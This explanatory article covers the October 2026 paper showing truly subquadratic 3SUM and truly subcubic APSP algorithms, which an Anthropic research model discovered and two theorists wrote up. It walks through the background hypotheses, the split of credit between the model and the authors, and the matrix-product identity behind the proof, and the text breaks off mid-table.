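# The October 2026 write-up of an AI proof that 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths have faster algorithms

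## The two problems and the belief that they could not be solved much faster

On 5 October 2026, Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT posted *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, a paper with faster algorithms for two old problems in computer science. An internal research model at the AI company Anthropic had found the central algorithm, and the two theorists wrote it up with their own simplifications and extensions. The new running times are only slightly below the old ones, but they refute the 3SUM hypothesis and the APSP hypothesis, two conjectures from which researchers had derived limits on how fast many other problems can be solved.

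### The textbook algorithms

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers sum to zero. For the list −9, −5, 1, 3, 6, 10 the answer is yes, because −9 + 3 + 6 = 0. Trying every triple would take on the order of n³ steps. The textbook method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and searches the rest for two numbers whose sum cancels it, which takes only about n² steps.

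With −9 fixed, the target is 9. The search starts with the outermost pair, −5 and 10, which add up to 5. That is too small, and 10 is the largest partner available, so −5 cannot be in any pair that reaches 9 and drops out. Next, 1 and 10 add up to 11, which is too large, so 10 drops out. Then 1 and 6 add up to 7, so 1 drops out, and 3 and 6 add up to 9. Every step removes a number, so the search takes at most n steps for each fixed number and about n² steps overall. Computer scientists write this as O(n²), which means at most some constant times n² once n is large.

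A graph is a set of n points (vertices) with connections (edges) between them. In all-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, each edge has a number called its weight, and the task is to find the length of the shortest route between every two vertices. Suppose one-way edges lead from A to B with weight 4, from A to C with weight 1, from C to B with weight 2, and from B to D with weight 1. The direct edge from A to B has weight 4 and the route through C has total weight 3, so the distance from A to B is 3, and the distance from A to D is 4. Weights may be negative, but no round trip may have a negative total, since repeating it would make a route shorter each time and there would be no shortest one.

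The classical algorithm for all-pairs shortest paths, which Robert Floyd and Stephen Warshall published in 1962, starts with a table of direct edge lengths and then allows the vertices as intermediate stops, one at a time. When it allows a vertex k, it compares the current entry for every pair i, j with the length of the route from i to k to j and keeps the smaller number. With n vertices to allow and n² pairs to check for each, this takes O(n³) steps.

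The same task has a second form that matters for the proof. The min-plus product of two n×n tables A and B is the table whose entry at position (i, j) is the smallest value of A[i,k] + B[k,j] over all k. Theorists have known since the 1970s that a faster algorithm for either this product or APSP would give an equally fast algorithm for the other. The min-plus product has the same form as ordinary matrix multiplication, with addition in place of multiplication and the minimum in place of addition. Fast methods for ordinary matrices do not carry over directly because they rely on subtraction to undo addition, and taking a minimum cannot be undone. If the smaller of x and y is 3, and y is 3, then x could be any number from 3 upwards.

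### Savings smaller than any power of n

Researchers have been making small improvements to these running times for half a century. *Faster all-pairs shortest paths via circuit complexity* (Williams, 2014) lists the records for APSP. Michael Fredman was the first to get below n³, in 1975, by a factor of about log^(1/3) n, and by 2012 others had raised the saving to about log² n. Most of these algorithms compute the answers to very small subproblems in advance, store them in a table, and later look them up in a single step. A table that covers every possible input of b bits needs 2^b entries, so b can be at most a constant times log n if the table's size is to stay within a power of n. One lookup therefore replaces only about that much work.

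Williams used a different method to save more than any fixed power of log n. He turned the minimum of a short list of sums into a polynomial over the two-element number system (where 1 + 1 = 0), then used fast matrix multiplication to evaluate that polynomial on many inputs at once. His algorithm runs in n³/2^Ω(√log n) time, where Ω(√log n) means at least some constant multiple of √log n. There was no comparable improvement for 3SUM. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that the improvements there had all been polylogarithmic, meaning that they saved at most a fixed power of log n.

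These savings are easier to compare as powers of 2, with L standing for the base-2 logarithm of n. A fixed power of log n is 2 raised to a constant times log L, and Williams's saving is 2 raised to a constant times √L. A saving of n^ε, for a fixed ε above zero, is 2^(εL). However small ε is, εL eventually exceeds the other two exponents as n grows, so decades of progress had gained less than any such power of n.

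An algorithm is *truly subquadratic* if it runs in O(n^(2−ε)) time for some fixed ε > 0, and *truly subcubic* if it runs in O(n^(3−ε)) time. The write-up gives a truly subquadratic algorithm for 3SUM, which runs in O(n^1.9992) time, and a truly subcubic algorithm for APSP, which runs in O(n^2.9995) time, both for whole numbers of reasonable size.

The new algorithms should make no noticeable difference on a computer. For a list of a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, a saving of under two per cent, while log₂ n is about 30. n^0.0008 overtakes log₂ n only when n has some 5,300 digits. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the algorithms potentially impractical, with enormous constants hidden by the big-O notation. But the algorithms do lower the exponent, which is what the hypotheses were about.

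### Two hypotheses, neither of them a theorem

Both hypotheses refer to a standard idealised computer, the word RAM with words of O(log n) bits. It can add, compare or look up numbers of ordinary size in one step each. In the form that the write-up refutes, they are:

- **The 3SUM hypothesis:** 3SUM on n integers of polynomial size requires n^(2−o(1)) time.
- **The APSP hypothesis:** APSP on n-vertex graphs with polynomially bounded integer weights requires n^(3−o(1)) time.

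"Polynomial size" means that no number exceeds n^c in absolute value, for some constant c. The term o(1) is a quantity that approaches zero as n grows, so the first hypothesis allows a running time of n²/log² n but rules out n^(2−ε) for every fixed ε > 0. Williams's algorithm was also compatible with the second hypothesis. *New Techniques for Proving Fine-Grained Average-Case Hardness* (2020) adds the condition that the graph be dense, with a number of edges proportional to n². Faster APSP algorithms have long existed for graphs with few edges.

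The use of 3SUM as a yardstick began in computational geometry with a 1995 paper by Anka Gajentaan and Mark Overmars. APSP has served the same purpose in graph algorithms since at least the early 2000s, according to *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses* (2022). As late as March 2026, *Universe Reduction for APSP* listed the two among the three "believable core assumptions" of the field. The third, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerns the satisfiability of logical formulas.

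Nobody had proved either one. Lower bounds that hold for every possible algorithm are very rare for natural problems. The time hierarchy theorems guarantee that for a given running time t(n), some problems can be solved in t(n) but not in t(n)^(1−ε). But Vassilevska Williams (2025) points out in *A fine-grained approach to algorithms and complexity* that the hard part is finding where particular natural problems lie. Other theorems cover restricted machines. Leslie Kerr proved in 1970 that an APSP algorithm that may only add and compare numbers needs on the order of n³ operations. Her theorem does not cover algorithms that also work with the digits of the numbers or their remainders after division.

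The two hypotheses differ in scope and support from P ≠ NP, the best-known unproved assumption in the subject. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning at most a fixed power of n steps. NP contains those whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. 3SUM and APSP both have polynomial-time algorithms, so P ≠ NP does not determine whether the right exponent for 3SUM is 2 or 1.5. The refutation of the two hypotheses also does not settle whether P equals NP.

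Bill Gasarch had described this difference in support about two years before the refutation, in a draft he published afterwards in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He believed that P ≠ NP for two reasons. The first was that many people had tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes a logical formula true. The second, which he found more compelling, was that by the Cook–Levin theorem such an algorithm would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. For 3SUM and APSP he had only the failed searches, and he regretted it: "There is no Cook-Levin-type theorem for 3SUM." He still believed both hypotheses.

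In 2010 Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams proved that either APSP and a large collection of other graph and matrix problems all have truly subcubic algorithms, or none of them does. People had worked on many of these problems separately, and all had stopped at the cubic barrier. This was some evidence that APSP was hard, though failed attempts, even at dozens of equivalent problems, are weaker evidence than a theorem about all of NP. In 2014 Ryan Williams wrote that this theory had "nurtured some pessimism" about truly subcubic APSP. But he also noted in the same paper that Fredman's 1975 method needs only O(n^2.5) comparisons, if all other work is ignored. The distances could therefore be determined from far fewer than n³ comparisons, and the obstacle was organising the computation.

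### Reductions, read as hardness and as algorithms

The equivalences are proved with fine-grained reductions, the main tool of *fine-grained complexity*, which studies the exact exponents of running times. A fine-grained reduction from problem A to problem B, relative to running times a(n) and b(n), turns any algorithm for B that runs in O(b(n)^(1−ε)) time, for some ε > 0, into an algorithm for A that runs in O(a(n)^(1−δ)) time, for some δ > 0. As Vassilevska Williams describes in *Fine-Grained Algorithms and Complexity* (2016), researchers usually imitate the theory of NP-hardness by picking a key problem, conjecturing that its known running time is essentially the best possible, and reducing it to as many other problems as possible.

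A geometric problem called GeomBase is a good small example. Given n points with integer coordinates on the three horizontal lines at heights 0, 1 and 2, the task is to decide whether some non-horizontal line passes through three of them. 3SUM has an equivalent version with three lists, where the task is to decide whether there are numbers a, b and c, one from each list, with a + b = c. Each a can be turned into the point (2a, 0), each b into (2b, 2), and each c into (c, 1). A point at height 1 lies on the line through a point at height 0 and a point at height 2 exactly when it is their midpoint. The midpoint of (2a, 0) and (2b, 2) is (a + b, 1), so the three points are in line exactly when a + b = c. For instance, if a = 4, b = 2 and c = 6, the points are (8, 0), (4, 2) and (6, 1), and the third is halfway between the other two.

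Drawing the points takes about n steps, so the construction would turn any O(n^1.9) algorithm for GeomBase into an O(n^1.9) algorithm for 3SUM. For thirty years, geometers instead used it to argue that GeomBase needs n² steps, because 3SUM presumably does.

By the reduction above, a faster algorithm for GeomBase would give a faster one for 3SUM. Applying the new 3SUM speed-up to GeomBase requires a reduction in the opposite direction, which is just as easy. Points at horizontal positions p, r and q on the lines at heights 0, 1 and 2 lie on a straight line exactly when p + q = 2r, which is again a 3SUM question. For many other problems, only the first kind of reduction exists. Those reductions remain correct, as *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) observes, but they no longer give any reason to think that the problems are hard.

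The write-up uses old reductions in this way. Theorists had reduced both 3SUM and APSP to a problem about triangles in graphs to show that the triangle problem was hard. The model's algorithm solves a version of the triangle problem quickly, and the reductions convert it into algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. The reductions are also part of the reason the exponents look odd, because a reduction designed to show hardness only has to preserve some saving, however small, and δ can be much smaller than ε.

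### Algorithms that make random choices

Many reductions in this area are *randomized*, meaning that they make random choices. A *deterministic* algorithm makes none, so it does the same thing every time on the same input. For a randomized algorithm, it matters what can go wrong when the choices are unlucky.

A common way to shrink large numbers is to pick a random prime p and keep only each number's remainder after division by p. If three numbers sum to zero, their remainders sum to a multiple of p. But an unlucky prime can produce a false match. In the earlier list −9, −5, 1, 3, 6, 10, for example, 1 + 3 + 10 is 14, which is a multiple of 7, so these three numbers look like a solution when p = 7. An algorithm that answers yes at the first match will sometimes be wrong. Theorists call an algorithm whose answer is correct only with high probability a *Monte Carlo* algorithm, and Williams's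 2014 algorithm for APSP was one. If the algorithm instead checks each match against the original numbers and keeps searching when the match is false, it is a *Las Vegas* algorithm, which means its answer is always right and an unlucky prime only makes it slower.

The stated running time of a Las Vegas algorithm is its expected time, averaged over its random choices. This is nearly as good as a firm bound, because a run that takes more than twice the expected time can be stopped and restarted with new random choices. Each run has at most a 1/2 chance of taking that long, so the probability that c·log₂ n runs in a row all do is at most n^(−c).

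The two hypotheses also covered randomized algorithms, so a randomized algorithm would have been enough to refute them. The write-up goes further for integers, where its algorithms for 3SUM and APSP are deterministic. For arbitrary real numbers, which the algorithms may only add, subtract and compare, it gives randomized algorithms of the Las Vegas type, with expected times of O(n^1.998) for 3SUM and O(n^2.998) for APSP. Six weeks later, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) removed the randomness from the real-number case in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*.

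### The cost of multiplying matrices

The new algorithm itself multiplies matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each entry in the product of two n×n matrices is the inner product of a row of the first and a column of the second, meaning the sum of the n products of their corresponding entries. There are n² entries and each takes n multiplications, so the direct method takes about n³ steps.

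In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, using some extra additions and subtractions. The method still works when the entries are themselves matrices, so one can multiply two large n×n matrices by cutting each into quarters and applying the method again to each of the seven block multiplications, down to single numbers. This saves one multiplication in eight at every level and reduces the total number of multiplications to about n^2.81.

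The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, measures how far such methods can go. It is the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of all numbers τ for which O(n^τ) arithmetic operations suffice to multiply two n×n matrices. It is at least 2 because the product has n² entries. When the write-up appeared, the best upper bounds on ω were just below 2.372. Within a day, on 6 October, OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4. On 24 November it released a matching lower bound, which shows that ω is exactly 9/4. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, called the lower bound the bigger shock.

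The proof for 3SUM and APSP uses a *thin* matrix product, which multiplies an N×D matrix by a D×N matrix, where D is a small power of N. The result is an N×N matrix whose entries are inner products of length D, so the direct method takes N²·D multiplications. Fast square multiplication reduces this to about N²·D^(ω−2) operations, because both matrices can be cut into D×D blocks, which gives (N/D)² block products of about D^ω operations each. With the old bound on ω, the total is roughly N²·D^0.372.

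Even the remaining factor can be almost eliminated. In 1982 Don Coppersmith showed how to compute a thin product with D up to N^0.172 in O(N² log² N) operations. That is O(log² N) operations per entry of the result, although each entry is a sum of D products. His algorithm applies a recursion like Strassen's directly to rectangular blocks. A second algorithm in the same paper, which the write-up builds on, starts from an identity due to Arnold Schönhage that computes two small rectangular products together with fewer multiplications than they would need separately. The savings multiply over many levels of recursion until they cancel almost the whole factor D. Later work extended the range of D to N^0.321 using N^(2+o(1)) operations, which is N² up to factors smaller than any power of N. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended the range to N^0.5,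 using the methods of OpenAI's October proof.

Any algorithm that computes a full N × N matrix product takes at least N² time, however thin the factors are, because it has to write down N² entries. This was the obstacle for the triangle problem behind 3SUM and APSP. Its instances need only a small part of such a product, but fast matrix multiplication computes all of it.

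## What the model proved and what the two authors changed

The model's proof gets past this obstacle with an algorithm that computes only a chosen set of entries in a thin matrix product. The model found the algorithm while working on a problem in cryptography.

### An assignment in cryptography

In a statement at the end of the write-up, Alman and Vassilevska Williams say that an Anthropic employee had set an internal model to work on unsolved questions in theoretical cryptography, including one about constructions that rely on the difficulty of a problem called Zero-k-Clique. The model's task was to verify and improve these constructions, but it developed the new algorithm instead.

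Zero-k-Clique is the problem of finding k vertices in a weighted graph that are all joined to one another and whose edge weights sum to zero. For a fixed k, a graph with n vertices has on the order of n^k sets to try, and theorists had conjectured that no algorithm is substantially faster than trying them all. Cryptography needs the stronger assumption that the problem is this hard on average, when the weights are random. Users have to generate their keys at random, so a problem that was hard only for a few unusual inputs would leave most keys unprotected. The statement cites two papers on cryptography of this kind, one from 2019 that Vassilevska Williams co-wrote and one from 2025 that Alman co-wrote.

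The smallest case, k = 3, is the Exact Triangle problem, which asks whether a weighted graph contains a triangle whose three weights sum to zero. It connects to 3SUM and APSP because theorists had already reduced both problems to it.

Larger values of k also reduce to Exact Triangle, by a method that Jaroslav Nešetřil and Svatopluk Poljak published in 1985. For k = 6, one builds a new graph with a vertex for every pair of vertices in the old one, or about n² vertices. With suitable weights, a zero-weight triangle in the new graph corresponds to a zero-weight clique of six vertices in the old one. The write-up's algorithm for Exact Triangle runs in O(n^2.9983) time, so on n² vertices it takes O(n^5.9966) time, compared with about n⁶ for exhaustive search. A truly faster algorithm for triangles therefore refutes the conjecture for every larger k too.

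The model first developed an algorithm for the average case and then one for the worst case, which has to work on every input. The average-case algorithm already contradicted the cryptographic assumption. But the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses are about the worst case, so an algorithm that is fast only on random inputs would not have refuted them.

A person chose the subject and set the task, and the model then worked without human input, producing 16 million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, about three quarters of an English word on average, so the output was equivalent to roughly 12 million words, hundreds of times the length of the finished paper. The statement does not include the number of other open problems the employee tried, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such sessions end in a discovery.

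### A few weeks under a confidentiality agreement

Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two authors in September 2026, under a confidentiality agreement. It offered them compensation and gave them access to the public version of Claude. In their statement, they do not say whether they accepted the compensation. They posted the paper on 5 October, so they had at most five weeks to study the proof, change it and write it up. They did this as individuals, outside their duties at Columbia and MIT, and they state that the opinions in the paper are not those of either university.

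The authors used Claude throughout the project to help with writing, create figures and check mathematical details, so their changes to the model's proof were also partly AI-assisted. They take full responsibility for the contents. Once the paper was complete, Anthropic used an internal model to check the paper's main results in Lean, a proof assistant that verifies every step of a formally written proof.

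This account of the model's proof relies on the two authors' description of it. Readers can compare more sources for the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns the time needed to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable. OpenAI announced a refutation in late October. Anthropic then released its own paper in its public repository of formal mathematics, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The theorists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted further proofs that aimed for simplicity over the best bounds. Readers can compare these with the companies' papers to see what the experts simplified. Anthropic's repository also has a folder for 3SUM and APSP, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe it as a formalization of their own paper's theorems, written after they had made their changes.

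### What the authors received

The algorithm in the second section of the write-up is essentially the one Anthropic shared, with a different presentation and different numerical parameters. Given an N×D matrix X, a D×N matrix Y, and a list of at most N²/√D positions in their product, it computes the entries at those positions. Computing these entries one by one as inner products takes up to N²·√D multiplications in total, and computing the whole product takes at least N² steps. The algorithm takes fewer than N² steps, by a factor that is a fixed power of D.

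Most of that section of the paper explains older work by Strassen, Schönhage and Coppersmith. The last of its four parts introduces the new idea, which is to run a recursive matrix multiplication but carry out only the multiplications needed for the wanted entries, and to prove that there are few of them.

Anthropic also shared a reduction from Exact Triangle to this matrix problem. Together with the old reductions from 3SUM and APSP to Exact Triangle, this made a complete argument. The two hypotheses had already fallen before the authors changed anything, so both the discovery and the first proof are the model's. The authors' work consisted of explaining the proof and strengthening the theorem:

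| Part of the proof | As the authors received it | In the write-up | What the change affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix algorithm | Same algorithm, other parameters | Parameters that keep the proof simple | Mainly readability |
| Step from Exact Triangle | A different reduction | Known reductions, slightly modified | Readability and links to earlier work |
| Language | More algebra than necessary | No tensor language | Readability |
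| Citations | Many missing | Extensive account of earlier work | Attribution |
| Random choices | Randomized algorithm | Deterministic algorithm for integers | Strength of the theorem |
| Wanted positions | All given in advance | Also one at a time | Strength of the theorem |

### Citations in place of inventions

The model invented some parts of its proof that it could have taken from the literature. For the step from Exact Triangle, the authors replaced the model's reduction with known reductions to All-Edges Sparse Triangle, the problem of deciding for each edge of a graph whether it is part of a triangle. They explain that the known reductions suffice and strengthen the connection between the new algorithm and this problem.

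That connection matters to specialists because many hardness proofs already used All-Edges Sparse Triangle as an intermediate step. In 2010, Mihai Pătrașcu introduced its balanced form, in which the graph has three groups of vertices of roughly equal size. The write-up shows that the new algorithm solves a lopsided form, in which one group is much smaller than the other two. The algorithm does not speed up the balanced form, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest as a possible basis for new hardness hypotheses. A reader who had only the matrix algorithm and an unfamiliar reduction would have had to work out this distinction.

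The two authors write of the section containing the reductions, "Almost nothing in this section is new." It draws on papers published between 2010 and 2024. The theorems in those papers do not quite cover the matrix shapes that the algorithm needs, so the authors modified the constructions slightly. The model's reduction was unnecessary in the sense that these modified constructions could replace it. Replacing it did not affect whether the hypotheses are false. The effect of the replacement on the exponents is less clear, because the authors' statement does not compare how much of the speed-up each reduction preserves.

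The model's proof also omitted many citations. The finished paper credits earlier work for the reductions and for several techniques in the matrix algorithm. The algorithm first prepares combinations of the input numbers, using a method that goes back to a 1937 work by Frank Yates. It then skips every branch of the recursion that leads to no wanted entry. Engineers have long done something similar with the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into frequencies, when they need only some of its values. A closer precedent is a 2025 paper by Alman and Baitian Li on evaluating only part of a large recursive computation. The proof adds to these techniques a count that proves the shortened recursion needs few multiplications. The added citations don't change the theorem, but they make the model's contribution easier to identify.

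### A proof without tensors

Specialists usually describe fast matrix multiplication using tensors. A tensor here is a compact record of which products of input numbers add up to which outputs. Its *rank* is the smallest number of multiplications needed to compute all the outputs. Tensors suit the usual goal of computing a whole matrix product with as few multiplications as possible.

The write-up deliberately avoids tensor rank, partly to help readers who do not know the concept and partly because rank does not show which outputs use which multiplications. That matters because the new algorithm saves time by leaving out multiplications. Strassen's method for 2×2 matrices has rank seven, meaning it uses seven products, but the top-right entry of the result is a sum of only two of them, while the top-left entry combines four. Someone who wanted only the top-right entry could skip the other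 five products.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams conclude that researchers who want to improve the algorithm may need to find a different set of multiplications with a more suitable pattern, even when they already know the tensor's rank. The change of language makes it easier to see which property the proof depends on, but does not alter the theorem.

The authors also chose some of the numbers for simplicity. The version in the paper's second section requires N to be at least D^18 and saves a factor of about D^(1/18). Neither 18 is the best possible value, but they make the inequalities easy to check and are still good enough to refute both hypotheses.

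### A deterministic algorithm and a data structure

Two of the authors' changes produced stronger theorems. The model's proof was only for a randomized algorithm, which was enough to refute the hypotheses. The authors made the algorithm deterministic for integers, but they do not say which step of the model's proof used randomness.

The difficulty was in the reduction from Exact Triangle. The one published reduction with suitable parameters, by Vassilevska Williams and Yinzhan Xu in 2020, makes random choices. A 2024 reduction by Timothy Chan and Xu is deterministic, but it leads to the balanced triangle problem, which the new algorithm does not solve faster. The authors combined elements of both reductions with a known technique for choosing a suitable prime number without randomness. Some of the paper's other algorithms remain randomized, including one for the 0/1 Knapsack problem, which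 asks for the most valuable selection of items that fits within a weight limit.

The second strengthening is a data structure, which stores the input in a form that allows fast answers later. The model's algorithm needs the complete list of wanted positions at the start, while the authors' version prepares the two matrices first and then computes any single entry on request. The authors' version is at least as strong, because it can also work through a list one request at a time. For some ranges of parameters, it also refutes three conjectures about matrix problems that Jan van den Brand, Danupon Nanongkai and Thatchaphol Saranurak proposed in 2019. According to the statement, the two authors derived both the data structure and its connection to these conjectures.

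The data structure also improved the main running times. The simpler matrix algorithm solves Exact Triangle in about n^(3−1/648) time, which lowers the exponent roughly 0.00154 below 3. The data structure increases that reduction to 0.00175, and the running times in the paper's introduction come from this faster version.

The authors obtained the exponent 1.9992 through their own extension. Bill Gasarch wrote on Computational Complexity that Anthropic had obtained an O(n^1.9992) algorithm for 3SUM and that the paper was a "writeup" of it. He was right about who made the discovery, but not about who obtained that exponent. The paper's abstract can give the authors too much credit because it uses the conventional "we" for everything, including the design of the matrix algorithm, although the first page acknowledges that they did not come up with the proof.

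### Better exponents that the authors left out

During the project, Alman, Vassilevska Williams and Claude generated algorithms with slightly better exponents than the published ones. These algorithms were much more complicated, so the two authors left them out to keep the presentation as simple as possible.

They also point out two improvements that would take little extra work. They reduce APSP to the yes-or-no version of Exact Triangle, which keeps only a third of the saving. But the algorithm can also determine whether each edge lies in a zero-weight triangle. Using this directly would keep the whole saving and solve APSP in about n^2.9983 time, compared with the published n^2.9995.

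A 2016 reduction by Tsvi Kopelowitz, Seth Pettie and Ely Porat takes 3SUM directly to the lopsided triangle problem and keeps all of the saving from the matrix algorithm, while the published route keeps only a quarter. Using it would lower the running time for 3SUM from n^1.9992 to about n^1.9965. But the reduction is randomized, and the known way to remove its randomness loses far more of the saving, so the result would no longer be deterministic. The authors write that substantially better improvements than these "would be more exciting".

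## The central problem, computing chosen entries of a thin matrix product, and the identity used to solve it

All the new running times come from one theorem about matrices. Its input is an N×D matrix X, a D×N matrix Y, and a list W of positions in their thin product, which is N×N. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call these positions, and the entries at them, *wanted*. The task is to compute only the wanted entries.

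### The same task with graphs and with sets

For a small example, let N = 4 and D = 3, let both matrices contain only zeros and ones, and suppose that three of the sixteen entries of XY are wanted:

| Wanted position | Row of X | Column of Y | Entry of XY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1·1 + 1·1 + 0·0 = 2 |
| Row 2, column 4 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0·1 + 1·0 + 1·1 = 1 |
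| Row 3, column 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1·0 + 0·0 + 0·1 = 0 |

The matrices also describe a graph. It has an outer vertex for each of the four rows and each of the four columns, and three middle vertices. Each 1 in a row or column is an edge from its outer vertex to the corresponding middle vertex. Row 2 has edges to middle vertices 2 and 3, and column 4 has edges to middle vertices 1 and 3, so they have one common neighbour, middle vertex 3, which is why their entry in the table is 1. If the two vertices of each wanted pair are also joined by an edge, every common neighbour of the pair completes a triangle. The task then becomes the lopsided triangle problem from the previous section, with the middle vertices as the small group.

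One can also read each row and column as a set. Row 2 is the set {2, 3}, column 4 is the set {1, 3}, and their entry is the size of the intersection. Deciding whether such pairs of sets intersect is the Set Disjointness problem, in its *offline* form if the pairs are known in advance. That problem and the triangle problem only require knowing whether an entry is zero, but the matrix algorithm finds its exact value.

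Matrices with larger or negative entries are only slightly harder. One can separate the positive entries from the negative ones and split each number into binary digits, so that a 5 is recorded as a 1 in the matrix for 4 and a 1 in the matrix for 1. A product of matrices with b-bit entries then becomes O(b²) products of 0/1 matrices with the same wanted positions. Since b is O(log N) here, counting common neighbours is as general as the matrix problem, up to logarithmic factors.

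Theorists had reason to think that fast matrix multiplication could not help with such problems. On a graph with m edges, the best method for the balanced triangle problem, which Noga Alon, Raphael Yuster and Uri Zwick published in 1997, takes O(m^(2ω/(ω+1))) time. It treats vertices with few neighbours directly and uses matrix multiplication for the others. Even if ω were 2, this would be m^(4/3). The reductions from 3SUM and APSP produce graphs with n vertices and about √n neighbours per vertex, so m is about n^1.5 and m^(4/3) is about n². Directly checking the neighbours of one endpoint of each edge also takes about n² steps. The new algorithms for square matrices do not change this, including the one explained in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026). With ω = 9/4, the method takes about n^2.08 steps on these graphs,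 slower than the direct check.

### The theorem and the two obvious methods

Theorem 1 of the paper applies when D is at most N^(1/18), the entries of X and Y are integers of polynomial size, and W contains at most N²/√D positions. A deterministic algorithm then computes all the wanted entries in O(N²/D^0.063) operations on integers of O(log N) bits.

Both matrices can be full of non-zero numbers, and the wanted positions can be anywhere in the product. The task therefore differs from ordinary sparse matrix multiplication, where most input entries are zero. Alman and Vassilevska Williams do not expect their technique to give new algorithms for that problem.

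For D = 1,000,000, the algorithm compares with the two obvious methods as follows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Method | Operations | As a multiple of N² when D = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate inner products | N²·√D | 1,000 |
| Whole product | N^(2+o(1)) | At least 1 |
| New algorithm | N²/D^0.063 | About 0.42 |

In this example, one entry in a thousand is wanted, and the new algorithm takes less than half an operation per entry of the full product. The example is far from practical, because N would have to be at least 10^108.

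Computing each wanted entry as a separate inner product takes |W|·D multiplications, where W is the set of wanted positions. This is fewer than N² only when |W| < N²/D. The reductions from 3SUM and APSP lead to N²/√D wanted positions, which is √D times that limit.

The theorem also has a more general form. For every ε below 0.1204 and every κ above zero, there is some γ above zero such that the algorithm takes O(N²/D^γ) operations whenever D ≤ N^ε and |W| ≤ N²/D^κ. The wanted entries can therefore be much denser than one in √D, as long as their share shrinks as some power of D, but the saving is then smaller.

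### Strassen's recursion as a tree

The algorithm has the same overall structure as Strassen's method, which multiplies two 2×2 matrices A and B using seven products. Each product multiplies a combination of entries of A by a combination of entries of B. Two of them are a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. Their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top-right entry of AB.

For larger matrices, the a's and b's are blocks, and the recursive calls form a tree that branches seven ways at each level. For 2^L × 2^L matrices, the blocks shrink to single numbers after L levels, so the tree has 7^L ends, or *leaves*. The algorithm multiplies numbers only at the leaves, so two 4×4 matrices take 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the direct method.

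On the way down the tree, the algorithm adds and subtracts blocks to prepare the two numbers for each leaf. This is the *encoding*. On the way up, it combines the results into the entries of the product, which is the *decoding*. In Strassen's method, both steps take little work. The 7^k calls at depth k each work on blocks with about 4^(L−k) entries, so the total is the sum of 7^k·4^(L−k) over all levels. The terms grow towards the leaves, and the sum is at most a constant times 7^L, the number of leaves.

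### Ten multiplications for two unrelated products

Alman and Vassilevska Williams keep the tree but replace Strassen's identity with one that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. It combines two small tasks that have no variables in common:

- The *outer product* of (x₁, x₂, x₃) and (y₁, y₂, y₃) consists of the nine numbers xᵢyⱼ. In matrix terms, it is a 3×1 matrix times a 1×3 matrix.
- The *inner product* of two lists of four numbers is the single number p₁₁q₁₁ + p₁₂q₁₂ + p₂₁q₂₁ + p₂₂q₂₂. In matrix terms, it is a 1×4 matrix times a 4×1 matrix.

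Done separately, the two tasks take nine and four multiplications, or 13 in total. Schönhage's identity does both with ten, but leaves some error terms in the outer product. It refuted the approximate version of Strassen's 1973 conjecture that computing two unrelated tasks together takes as many multiplications as computing them separately.

The identity first extends the 2×2 tables of p's and q's to 3×3 tables, called p̂ and q̂:

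```
         p11         p12        0
p̂  =     p21         p22        0
      −p11−p21    −p12−p22      0

         q11         q12     −q11−q12
q̂  =     q21         q22     −q21−q22
          0           0          0
```

The extra row in p̂ makes every column sum to zero, and the extra column in q̂ makes every row sum to zero. Nine of the ten multiplications are

Pᵢⱼ = (xᵢ + p̂ᵢⱼ)(yⱼ + q̂ᵢⱼ), for i and j from 1 to 3,

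and the tenth is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃). The identity states that the sum of the nine products minus the tenth is exactly the inner product of the p's and q's.

To prove it, one multiplies out the brackets in each Pᵢⱼ, which gives four kinds of terms, and adds up each kind over all i and j:

- The terms xᵢyⱼ add up to (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃), which the tenth product removes.
- The terms xᵢq̂ᵢⱼ cancel. For a fixed i, they add up to xᵢ times the sum of row i of q̂, which is zero.
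- The terms p̂ᵢⱼyⱼ cancel in the same way. For a fixed j, they add up to yⱼ times the sum of column j of p̂, which is zero.
- The terms p̂ᵢⱼq̂ᵢⱼ add up to the inner product. The zeros in the third column of p̂ and the third row of q̂ remove everything outside the original 2×2 tables.

As a check with numbers, let x = (1, 2, 3) and y = (1, 1, 2). Let p₁₁ = p₂₂ = 1, q₁₁ = 2 and q₂₂ = 3, and let the other p's and q's be zero. The rows of p̂ are then (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), and those of q̂ are (2, 0, −2), (0, 3, −3) and (0, 0, 0). The nine products are:

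| | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 | (1 + 1)(1 + 2) = 6 | (1 + 0)(1 + 0) = 1 | (1 + 0)(2 − 2) = 0 |
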